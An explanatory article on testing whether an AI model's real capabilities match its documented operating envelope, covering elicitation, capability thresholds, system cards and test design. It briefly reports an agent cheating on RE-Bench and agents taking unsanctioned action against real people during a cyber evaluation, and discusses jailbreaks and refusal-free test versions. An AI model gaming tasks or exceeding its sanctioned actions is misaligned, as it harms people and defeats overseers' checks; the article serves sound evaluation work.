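# Checking whether an AI model's real capabilities match its documented operating envelope

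## What an operating envelope is, and the two questions to ask of it

An operating envelope is the documented set of tasks, conditions and ability limits that an organisation has evidence for and relies on when it sets an AI model's permissions and safeguards. For example, a company that uses a language model to answer customers' letters might record that the model handles letters in English and French of up to ten pages, and makes an error in about one reply in fifty. It might also record that the model cannot find security flaws in software, and therefore let the model read its code. If that last entry is wrong, the model could find security flaws in the company's code, and the company would not learn this from how well the model answers letters.

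There are two questions to ask about such a record. The first is envelope fit, which is whether the record includes all of the model's real capabilities and none that the model lacks. The second is performance inside the envelope, which is how often and how well the model succeeds at the tasks, and under the conditions, that the record covers. Performance is much easier to measure because the record lists what to test.

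### From aircraft to language models

The term "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the region of airspeed, altitude and load within which it can fly safely, and engineers draw it as a closed curve on a graph. The wing stalls if the aircraft flies too slowly, and the structure may break if it flies too fast or pulls out of a dive too hard. Engineers calculate the curve from the aerodynamics and the strength of the airframe, and test pilots then check it by flying towards it in small steps. This works because the axes are few, everyone knows them in advance, and the physics is mostly smooth, so a flight at 300 knots gives good grounds for predicting what will happen at 310.

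Automated driving has a closely related concept, the operational design domain. In SAE J3016, the automotive engineers' standard for driving automation, it means the operating conditions under which a driving system is "specifically designed to function", wording that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day and type of road. The entry *operational design domain* in the international vocabulary for transport systems gives the example of a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and on well-maintained roads. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer must demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within its conditions, detects when they are no longer met, and then reaches a safe state. A developer who cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions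 may have to narrow them.

A design domain describes the conditions engineers designed a vehicle for, but not how well the vehicle performs in them. NIST, the US standards institute, proposed an Operating Envelope Specification to complement the design domain and support measurement, testing and eventually certification.

In all of these documents, the task is driving and only the conditions vary. The international specification for design domains, which iTeh's *Road Vehicles* summarises, treats the domain of a "level 5" vehicle as unlimited because the vehicle can operate everywhere, but its task is still only driving. A general-purpose model has no such fixed task. A language model that can draft a contract may or may not also be able to plan a chemical synthesis, and a description of conditions such as roads and weather doesn't cover that difference.

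The term is also used for frontier AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies risk methods from nuclear power and aerospace to AI, and describes the "safe operating envelope" of a general-purpose system as "far from intuitive". SAE, ISO and NIST wrote their vehicle definitions around roads, traffic and automated driving, so those definitions are little help with such systems. A developer who uses the phrase about a language model therefore needs to define it, and a reader should look for that definition before relying on the claim.

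### Ability, record and permission

People often confuse three sets of tasks: those the model can do, those the organisation has recorded that it can do, and those the organisation permits users to do with it. Envelope fit is how closely the first set matches the second. The organisation uses the record afterwards to decide what to permit.

The table shows how this works for an imaginary model at a law firm.

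| Task | Can the model do it? | Entry in the record | Does the firm permit it? | Envelope fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an English contract | Yes | Can | Yes | Match |
| Translate a contract into Welsh | No | Can | Yes | Mismatch: claimed ability absent |
| Find an exploitable flaw in the firm's software | Yes | None, or "cannot" | The firm has made no rule | Mismatch: unrecorded ability |
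| Write a convincing phishing email | Yes | Can | No | Match |

People tend to get the last row wrong. The firm knows about the ability and forbids its use, so the record is true. If a user still gets the model to write a phishing email, a safeguard has failed and needs repair, but the entry doesn't need correcting. The flaw-finding row is worse in one respect. Nobody saw a reason to build a safeguard there, so the firm has none.

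A model may also lack an ability that its envelope lists. This can look like an ordinary disappointment, such as a bad Welsh translation that a client complains about. It becomes a safety matter when a safeguard depends on the missing ability. For example, if the firm uses a second model to screen the first one's code for malicious changes, but the second model can't recognise them, the firm has no working monitor for those changes.

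Developers' own frameworks similarly separate ability from permission. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, testers typically assess a version of the model that has no safety mitigations yet, and the company assigns a risk level on that basis. Meta also commits to publishing a report with each release that covers test results, elicitation and mitigations, which amounts to a record in the sense used here. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise defines its capability levels by the severe risk a model could pose "without additional mitigations". An output filter illustrates why the assessment comes before mitigations. A perfect filter would stop every harmful answer from reaching users, so the filtered product would lack the harmful ability. The model behind the filter would still have it, and would show it again if someone switched the filter off or copied the model's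 weights.

### Capability, performance and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when it has stated resources and someone effectively directs it at the task. Its performance is what it did in a particular set of trials, with whatever prompt, tools and time limit the tester chose. Its propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice.

Real measurements often mix capability and propensity. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of AI safety testing, gives truthfulness as an example. A truthful answer takes both accurate information (capability) and a tendency to report it honestly (propensity), so a model can become more truthful just by knowing more. The review also mentions a run on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the testing organisation METR, in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 cheated instead of solving the task properly. That run alone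 doesn't show whether the agent could have solved it.

The definition includes "stated resources" because "the model can do it" is incomplete on its own. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) attach to any result the identity of the system, including its version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant. They also attach its operating context, which covers the settings, tools, and budget of text or queries it had. The same weights may deserve different entries with and without a code interpreter.

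Capability shouldn't be defined simply as the success rate, partly because models also fail for reasons unrelated to capability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faulty parsing of answers among these reasons. It treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar test items.

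Models also succeed by accident. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "65" to whatever comes next, then asks for 46 plus 19. The reply is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add. Correct answers on a published test are also no evidence of the tested ability if the model has memorised them, though in this case the tester may not know that it has.

One traditional philosophical view of human abilities is that a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. Roughly the same definition can be applied to models. A model can do a task if there are some conditions (a prompt, a set of tools, a way of sampling its outputs) under which it reliably succeeds across a range of instances of the task whenever it "tries". Trying in this sense doesn't require intentions. An output counts as a try if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at the task.

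A tester can check this by changing the input. If 19 is changed to 20, a model that is adding will reply 66. If "46 plus 19" is reworded as "the sum of 46 and 19", it will still reply 65. The model under the standing instruction fails the first check, so the tester discards its correct reply along with the other outputs that were not attempts at the task. The tester then calculates the success rate on the remaining outputs and repeats the process under several sets of conditions. The check is limited for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input changes the task, so there is little to hold constant.

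On this account, training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly lowers how often it tries to fulfill them, and usually has little effect on how often it succeeds when it does try. If a model refuses every request for malware in ordinary use, that shows a propensity to refuse but doesn't establish whether the model can write malware.

A model could be trained so thoroughly against attempting a task that no prompt gets it to try. It seems odd to say that such a model has the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. For a record that governs safeguards, the useful question is probably whether anyone with the access the organisation is worried about can get the model to try. Someone who has the weights and can retrain the model has more ways to do this than someone who can only type into a chat window.

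### One success in a hundred

Now take a task that a model solves once in a hundred attempts. Can it do the task?

It depends first on the other ninety-nine outputs. If they were refusals, or answers to some other question, they don't count as tries under this account, which leaves one try and one success. That suggests the model has the ability, but a single try is weak evidence of reliability, so the tester's next step is to find a prompt that produces more tries.

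If the ninety-nine were real attempts that failed, the one success might still be luck. A model that picks one of a hundred possible codes at random will also open the lock about once in a hundred tries, and it has no ability worth recording. Random text, however, would essentially never produce a working program several hundred lines long. Some test designers therefore limit the chance of a correct guess. Grey and Segerie report that the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, must leave less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the work.

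If the success was not a fluke, the account still requires some conditions under which success is reliable, and repeated attempts may provide them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63% for 100 attempts, 95% for 300 and 99% for 459. For a user who can recognise a correct result automatically, for example because a program either runs or crashes, the model plus a few hundred attempts is a reliable tool. It is not reliable for a user who has to check each result by hand, or who gets only one attempt because a failure sets off an alarm. The formula also doesn't apply if the 1% is an average over different tasks, where the model always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, because repeated attempts don't help with the tasks it never solves.

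Whether the checking program counts as part of "the model" or of something larger is partly a matter of convention, and reasonable people differ. The record only has to make clear which definition its author used.

Researchers who need a yes or no usually set a threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) sorts tasks into three groups by success probability: those where success is effectively impossible, those in a high-variance region, and those above a chosen floor that separates stable capability from "lucky guesses". A success rate of one in a hundred would normally fall into the high-variance region. The security firm Irregular suggests, in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, choosing a success rate beforehand, such as 10%, and finding the difficulty at which the model's results cross it. With a 10% threshold, the model would count as unable to do our task.

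A fixed threshold makes models easier to compare, but it is a poor way to decide this entry, because what counts as reliable enough depends on the consequences of one success. A model that produces one good summary in a hundred is useless to the law firm, but an intruder might need only one working attack in a hundred. The entry should give the success rate with its uncertainty, the number of attempts and the means of checking, so that readers can apply a threshold suited to the harm. One success in a hundred trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5.4%, or from roughly four thousand attempts per success to eighteen.

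### Why 99% on the listed tasks leaves the others unmeasured

In the opposite case, a tester draws 1,000 trials at random from the tasks in the record and the model succeeds in 990. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from about 98.2% to 99.5%, and more trials would narrow it further. But the interval applies only to the set of tasks the tester sampled from. Tasks outside the record have zero weight in the average, so two models that both score 99% could differ completely on them.

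Abilities tend to come together, so a model that programs very well probably has some ability to find security flaws. Developers make use of this. Meta, for example, typically tests a model for cybersecurity risk once its coding reaches a certain standard. But the inference depends on background knowledge about how skills are related, which the coding score does not contain, and it gives developers only a reason to run another test. It also implies that the better a model does on the listed tasks, the more likely it is to have abilities nobody has listed.

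### Testing near the edge

Engineers already have a method for testing systems near their limits, and it is a natural one to try on AI models. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes how testers define the system's operational design domain, build test scenarios that approach or exceed its boundaries, and measure how performance degrades as conditions get harder. For a car's cameras, engineers might test in increasingly thick fog until they find the visibility at which a human has to take over. They then set the operating limit at a somewhat higher visibility.

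This method works well for the parts of a language model's envelope that vary along an axis, such as document length, the number of steps in a task, or the rarity of the language. The company with the ten-page limit can test documents of twelve, twenty, and then fifty pages, and plot the errors.

An ability to find security flaws does not lie further along any of those axes, so a tester could keep lengthening the letters and never discover it. The Turing Institute warns in its list of limitations that results may not generalise to new scenarios outside the boundary conditions tested. That warning covers rare events for a vehicle, but most of what a general-purpose model might do.

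The aircraft comparison fails in a second way. An aircraft stalls or breaks up outside its envelope, so its engineers look for the point where performance collapses. A model may perform well outside its documented envelope, and this should worry the people who set its permissions. Someone who looks only for degraded performance could see the model succeed past a stated limit and mistakenly record that as a good result.

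Tests of frontier models also mostly start from a list. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says capability assessments focus on whether a model has any of the "prespecified capabilities" in a developer's framework. Carro and colleagues cite a wider definition of capability evaluation that also includes unplanned and emerging abilities. An organisation that wants to claim that a model matches its envelope needs something like this wider evaluation, because testing only for named abilities can correct a record's existing entries but will rarely reveal missing ones.

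### Elicitation, and what a pass establishes

Test results for any ability depend on how hard the tester works to bring it out. This work is called elicitation, and it means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, more computation, repeated attempts or further training. Grey and Segerie describe several common forms. A tester can prompt the model to reason in explicit steps, or generate many answers and keep the best. A tester can also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in several steps. In METR's scaffold, one component writes a prompt, a second has the model produce candidate solutions, a third picks the most promising and a fourth carries it out. The loop then starts again, taking into account whatever went wrong.

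Further training is the debatable item on the list, since enough of it would teach the model something new. A common rule of thumb is that if a model shows an ability after very little further training, compared with its original training, it probably had the ability already.

The gap between casual and serious elicitation can be large. A model's success rate on a task varies with the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and other conditions, and its capability depends on the highest rate it can reach under any conditions within the stated resources. Testing it under one set of conditions therefore gives only a lower bound on its ability. If the model solved 40% of the tasks with a plain prompt, then it can solve at least 40%, allowing for sampling error and provided it had not memorised the answers. The result doesn't rule out 80% with a better scaffold.

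Safety arguments often need an upper bound on a model's capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) finds that many of them assume that if a model does not demonstrate an ability in testing, it likely cannot cause harm with it. But testers obtain only the best result of the methods they tried, and treating that result as an upper bound requires a further argument about the methods they did not try. Grey and Segerie write that evaluations of dangerous capabilities give "upper bounds" on risk, and Meta writes of capturing "the upper bound of risk" through maximum elicitation. Grey and Segerie also hold that tests can confirm an ability but can never definitively prove its absence, which is consistent with their first statement only if "upper bound" refers to what testers are aiming for.

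## How to write an envelope that a test can contradict

If a software company records that its coding agent has "limited autonomous ability", no test result can contradict the entry. Suppose the agent later finishes, on its own, a job that would have taken one of the company's engineers ten hours. Whoever wrote the entry can reply that this is still limited, and can give the same reply after a forty-hour job. An entry that fits every result also gives the company no grounds for choosing any particular safeguard.

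The company could instead have written that the agent, with a shell, no web access and 2 million tokens per attempt, completes fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a skilled engineer over 8 hours. (A shell lets the agent run commands on a computer. Tokens are short pieces of text, used to measure how much a model reads and writes.) As evidence, the company could report that the agent failed all 20 of its attempts. The entry may be false, and 20 attempts may be too few to support it, but someone who doubts it can run the agent with the same setup on more tasks of this length and count how many it completes.

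The company can also decide in advance how many successes would make it withdraw the entry. For example, it might withdraw the entry if the agent succeeds ten or more times in 100 fresh attempts. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the company would wrongly withdraw the entry slightly less than 3% of the time. If the true rate were 15%, it would catch the error about 94% of the time. Smaller errors are harder to catch. At a true rate of 8%, the agent would stay below ten successes about seven times in ten, so a company that cares about the difference between 5% and 8% needs a larger test.

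### What an entry contains

The full entry might look like this.

| Part of the entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Task family and difficulty | Features, bug fixes and migrations in the company's own code, each over 8 hours' work for a skilled engineer |
| Model version | The developer's snapshot of 3 August, tested 7 to 11 September |
| Tools and access | A shell, no web access, the company's own scaffold |
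| Computation per attempt | 2 million tokens |
| Number of attempts | 20, one at each of 20 tasks |
| Elicitation | The engineers' everyday prompt; no second tries, no further training |
| Success rate | 0 of 20 (95% confidence interval 0% to 17%) |
| Stated limit | Fewer than 5% |
| Safeguards that rely on it | The agent runs unattended overnight, and an engineer reviews its work each morning |

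The confidence interval runs well past 5%, so the evidence is thinner than the claim.

Most of the rows are there because changing them can greatly change the result, as with tools and scaffold. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison that held the model fixed and varied only the scaffold. The pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80%. They also built a pipeline around a very small model to look for nine flaws they had planted in a program. The pipeline found all nine. Without its hand-built parts, the same model found none by the stricter of two checks and two by the looser one. An entry that named only the model could therefore badly overstate or understate what the system can do.

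They conclude that whoever controls the system should be responsible for assessing an ability, and in their setting that is the party who builds the harness. The software company bought its model from a developer but wrote the scaffold itself, so on this view it can't just copy the developer's findings into its record.

Developers also sell the same model at several levels of computation. *GPT 5.5*, by the commentator thezvi, points out that GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with far more computation, and that OpenAI tested it separately only in some areas. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that users of Claude Opus 5.5 can't switch off its reasoning but can adjust how much effort it applies to a task. Applying a limit measured at one setting to a higher setting requires a separate argument.

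The success rate also depends on who or what judges success. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful content out of Claude Sonnet 4, and an AI judge scored 40% of them as successful. A person who read those responses found no usable harmful content. The judge had often given credit for neatly structured refusals. The zero reflects one reader's standard on a single pass, and two automated graders using a published rubric scored 4.9% and 11.6% as successful. For the coding agent, the company should write down whether "completes" means that the automated tests pass or that an engineer would accept the work, because the two can differ a lot on a task of this size.

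An entry can also avoid contradiction by being too narrow. If the company claimed only that the agent fails with one particular prompt, the claim would probably stay true and be useless. The entry in the table excludes web access, so a success with web access wouldn't contradict it. But if an engineer switches web access on in December, the company no longer has an entry for the agent it is running. The test conditions should therefore be at least as generous as those the agent will have in use, or those a misuser could arrange. The company's entry probably fails this standard already, because the test allowed no second tries and an engineer whose agent fails will often run it again.

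The row on safeguards makes a contradicted entry useful, though it is easy to leave out because it describes the company's decisions rather than the model. If a later test produces twelve successes in 100, the company can see from this row that it has to reconsider overnight running, and a new reader can see why the 5% mattered.

### Where these records exist today

The nearest thing to a public envelope is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, abilities, limits and safeguards. The wording can vary within one card. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes of cybersecurity, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This describes what Anthropic had observed as of September, so it would remain true even if an outsider later got the model to develop such a capability. On AI research, the company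 writes that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. Because that finding specifies a doubling, a measurement could contradict it, at least for someone with access to the internal measures.

The cards draw on the developers' safety frameworks, which contain capability thresholds. A threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. A finding that a model has not reached a threshold is a stated limit, and the developer relies on it when deciding to do without those safeguards. Developers also revise their thresholds, so an entry that reads "not reached" should name the version of the threshold. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

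A single model can need more than one entry in the safeguards row. Anthropic released its September model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Both have the same underlying abilities, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

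In the European Union, some developers also document their models under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts prepared to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It appeared on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the Act by adhering to the code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models are advanced enough to fall under the Act's rules on "systemic risk". The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the Commission's list.

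The code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, in which providers record the information they need to meet the Act's transparency obligation. The safety chapter describes practices for managing systemic risks, including risk tiers and trigger points for new tests. Signing the code is optional, but providers must meet the Act's obligations either way. Riegler and colleagues note that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from providers of systemic-risk models, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability. The code addresses providers of models, so a company that only builds a coding agent around someone else's model would not normally have to prepare documents under it, but that company still needs an envelope. A provider that completes the form has written an envelope only if its documents also state the model's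 limits and the conditions under which it tested them.

### The CB-1 and CB-2 findings for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers synthesizing non-novel weapons, and CB-2 covers synthesizing novel ones. In the September 2026 card, Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The CB-1 finding does not require proof that the model has the ability, because to "treat" a model as having an ability is to assume it has that ability when setting safeguards. If the assumption is wrong, the safeguards mainly harm legitimate biologists by obstructing their work. Help Net Security reports that these biologists' organisations can apply to Anthropic's verification programme for the life sciences.

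CB-2 is the stated limit, and an error there could be far more serious. Anthropic's reasons, given in the card's executive summary, are that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Claude Mythos 5.1 across its evaluations and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far the model can stand in for scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

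The summary gives the model version, the broad task family, the limit, the reasons for it and the safeguards in place. One would not expect a summary to include success rates, numbers of trials, tools or token budgets. Anyone who wants to repeat the tests would need to look for those in the body of the card, along with the further safeguards Anthropic would have required if it had judged that the model had reached CB-2.

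A direct demonstration that the model can guide someone through the synthesis of a novel weapon would contradict the finding, but nobody should wait for that. It is more practical to test the reasons behind the finding. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic attributed the earlier Claude Opus 5's weaker showing in biology partly to unproductive checking of its own work and poor judgment of how large a task was. A scaffold that capped the checking and fixed the scope of each step might remove some of that weakness. If Opus 5.5 fails in similar ways, the CB-2 finding depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to work around those failures, and the elicitation row becomes the most important one in the entry.

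The finding may also be wrong if Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5.1, which it made with some uncertainty, is wrong. Such comparisons are common. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 notes that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier compared with its more capable models. Thezvi describes the same reasoning for Opus 5 and accepts it, provided someone has confirmed that a lower price and higher speed don't change the answer. Price matters here because, at half the price, someone with a fixed budget for misuse gets twice as many attempts, which for some tasks is nearly as good as a better model.

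Small differences can also add up. If five models in a row are each modestly more capable than the one before, and each is recorded as below the threshold because its predecessor was, the fifth could be well above the threshold even though every comparison was reasonable. Comparing each new model with one fixed reference model, or repeating the full set of tests every few releases, would reveal the drift.

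Outside testers published clearer conditions for another part of the card. METR (2026) assessed how Opus 5.5 might affect AI research, using five tasks over 10 business days through Anthropic's API. METR discloses that the agreement was unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it, and that the work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. Anthropic writes in the card that external testing was consistent with its own finding on AI research. Because METR published its conditions, readers can see that its short, preliminary study, which has no bearing on CB-2, gives that finding modest support.

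### Published claims that omit the configuration

Someone writing an envelope may also draw on academic research, such as a paper whose abstract concludes that language models fail at diagnosing some disease. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited how much such papers disclose about what they tested. They searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly work, for papers dated January 2022 to April 2026. From 112,303 records, they kept 18,574 papers that evaluated a named language model on an applied task, mainly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of the 4,766 papers with a machine-readable copy. The researchers checked the extraction by coding a smaller sample by hand.

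Only 18.4% of the papers gave the date of the evaluation in their full text. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% disclosed in the full text whether it was on, and 2.2% did so in the abstract. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% disclosed whether the model had access to any. Far more papers, 71.9%, described their prompting strategy. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, about 1.2%, disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The share was higher in 2026, at 3%.

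An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. This matters because those models were often not the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the leading public model at the time of testing. That is roughly 30% more than the distance by which Claude Opus 4.5 leads the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The median paper's gap grew by about 4 points a year.

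The size of the gap is less certain than its direction because most papers gave no test date, so the audit usually had to use an assumed date of 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the evaluations, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change with a current model and better elicitation. They predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but the data didn't support this. Their sample consists of academic papers, so the percentages can't be applied to system cards. The audit does show that a "cannot" copied from an abstract into an envelope will usually lack the information for most rows of the table, and that the full paper often doesn't include it either.

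A proposed remedy for academic papers is a 13-item reporting checklist that journal editors and reviewers would enforce and funders would require for grants.

### Publishing results as lower bounds

A similar proposal is for developers to publish each result as a lower bound and disclose how they elicited it, for example "at least 40%" with a given scaffold, token budget and number of attempts. If another laboratory then reaches 60% with a better scaffold, its result raises the bound instead of appearing to contradict the first.

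A lower bound can't replace a stated limit, however. The software company's 0 successes in 20 attempts give a lower bound of 0%. Every agent meets that bound, so the company's entry also needs the 5% limit.

The most obvious drawback of the proposal is the extra work, since a developer may test hundreds of abilities and would have to record a full set of conditions for each. Incentives are a harder problem. A developer that works hard at elicitation will publish higher figures for dangerous abilities than a rival that barely tries, and may then face more criticism or stricter safeguards. Disclosing the conditions helps only if readers look past the headline number and see how little the rival did.

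Disclosure could also help people who want to misuse the model. In the flaw-finding experiment by Riegler and colleagues, almost all of the ability came from the hand-built parts of the pipeline, so a developer who published such parts for a dangerous task would be publishing most of the ability. An attacker can learn how long to persist from the number of attempts alone, and could use the row on safeguards to find which protections rest on a weak assumption. If a developer publishes the test tasks, later models may memorise them.

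Developers could reduce the risk by publishing some details of a test and keeping the exact method private. The public entry would state whether the model had tools, how many tokens and attempts it had, how long the testers spent on elicitation and whether they trained it further. Regulators and outside evaluators would also receive the prompts and the scaffold. METR's summary partly follows this approach, since it gives the form of access, the time and the number of tasks but no method for doing anything harmful. However, only people with the private version could repeat the test exactly and so properly contradict the entry. That limit is probably worth accepting for weapons. There is much less reason to accept it for ordinary software tasks, where the company loses little by disclosing that its agent had a shell and 2 million tokens.

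## How to test whether the model can do more than the record says

The software company's coding agent failed all 20 of its long tasks, but it had only an everyday prompt, 2 million tokens and one try at each. It might have finished some of them with more help. To find out, the company has to repeat the test with more effort. It should decide beforehand how much effort is relevant and when to stop, because otherwise the engineers will tend to stop at the first result they like.

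### How much elicitation has changed results

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions they put to an OpenAI model. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on a problem set called MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A tester who had seen only the lower scores might have recorded that the model couldn't do multi-step arithmetic, which would have been wrong even though the scores were accurate. Today's reasoning models work in steps without being told to, so the added sentence is now mostly of historical interest.

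*Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (METR, 2024) found that OpenAI's updates to GPT-4 after its first release raised agents' success on METR's tasks by 26 percentage points, roughly the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR's own changes to prompts and tools added about 8 points, which was not statistically significant. A tester who works on a model for a few weeks can therefore miss much of what the developer later achieves with the same model.

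The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites work in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training computation would have.

Changing only the scaffold can matter just as much. In the command-line comparison that Riegler and colleagues cite, the same model passed from 20% to 80% of the tasks depending on the scaffold, so an entry based on the weakest scaffold would be 60 percentage points too low for users who can get the strongest.

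### Choosing whose effort to match

No test can cover everything anyone might try, so the tester has to choose whose effort the test should match. An ordinary user types a request and perhaps rewords it a few times. A skilled misuser may spend weeks on the same request, looking for ways around the model's refusals and, if the weights are public, retraining the model. The organisation's own engineers are easy to overlook because they mean no harm, but they can change the scaffold and the token limit whenever they like, and they will keep doing so to make the agent work better.

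The software company should match its engineers when it tests the model for overnight runs. The law firm should match a skilled outsider, because it fears attacks on its software.

According to AISI, malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power available to them. A tester can vary each of these by changing who writes the prompts, who picks the best answer and how many tokens the model can use. A malicious actor who doesn't know chemistry can generate a hundred answers to a chemistry question but can't tell which one is right, so a test in which a chemist picks the best of a hundred overstates what that actor could do.

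*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, advises estimating how much adversaries would realistically invest and which techniques they could reach. The forum also suggests leaving room for techniques discovered after release, or giving each result a limited period of validity. If the company is unsure which adversary to match, it should usually match the stronger one. The test will cost more and may lead to some unnecessary safeguards, but underestimating the adversary leaves a dangerous ability without safeguards.

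### Setting aside the final tasks

The tester should divide the tasks into sets before anyone improves a prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a joint guide from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends three separate sets: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for a final test that nobody looks at until the tuning is over. The percentages are a rule of thumb. The guide mainly covers tests simpler than agent tasks, but the network expects many of the practices to carry over.

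Without a separate final set of tasks, engineers can mistake luck for progress. Suppose the company's engineers try 50 prompts on the same 20 tasks, and the agent's true success rate is 5% with every prompt. If the results are independent, there is about a 55% chance that at least one prompt scores 4 out of 20 or better. The engineers would then keep that prompt and report a success rate of at least 20%.

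The company therefore needs about 80 long tasks, 60 for tuning and 20 for the final test, plus a few for exploration. It can use jobs its engineers have already finished and logged the hours for. It has to roll the code back to its state before each job and delete the later history, or the agent may find the finished solution there.

### Repairing the test and removing refusals

The quickest step is to read transcripts of failed attempts, which takes a few hours and can show that the test was at fault. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several such faults. A limit on output length can cut off a response before it reaches the answer, and two programs for extracting answers can give different scores to identical text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, such as one with compressed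 weights. It recommends comparing a small first run with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference. This comparison catches only faults that noticeably lower the score, so a tester who already expects the model to fail can easily miss one.

A refusal doesn't show that a model can't do a task, so developers keep versions that refuse less often for testing. According to the Frontier Model Forum, ordinary safety training hides abilities that even people with few resources could reach through jailbreaks (prompts that get around refusals) or basic retraining. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a developer can use the same "helpful-only" version to test many abilities.

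A company that bought its model usually can't get such a version and may have to use jailbreaks. These are a poor substitute because they can make the model's answers worse. Riegler and colleagues cite work in which jailbreaks cut models' accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 92%. If a jailbroken model fails a hard task, the tester doesn't know whether the model lacks the ability or the jailbreak impaired it.

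A version without refusals is also dangerous. Few people should have access to it, and it should run in an isolated environment with no route to real targets. AISI has disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. An organisation that can't isolate the model should skip this step and write in the entry that refusals were in force. The software company can probably skip it anyway, since a model has little reason to refuse an ordinary bug fix, and the transcripts will show whether it did.

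### Improving the prompt and the scaffold

The engineers now work through the tuning tasks in a loop. They run the agent, sort its failures by cause, change one thing, and run it again, logging each change, the reason for it, and its effect. For example, if the agent loses track of its plan after a few hundred steps and often stops without running the tests, they could give it a file for notes and add a step that forces a test run.

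AISI lists other options, such as prompts that break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, and several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. The Frontier Model Forum advises sorting failures into three kinds: those a better prompt or tool would fix, those only some adversaries could overcome in some settings, and basic limits of the model. The agent's missing notes file is of the first kind. A failure that persists after engineers try many different fixes looks more like a basic limit, though they may not have thought of the right one.

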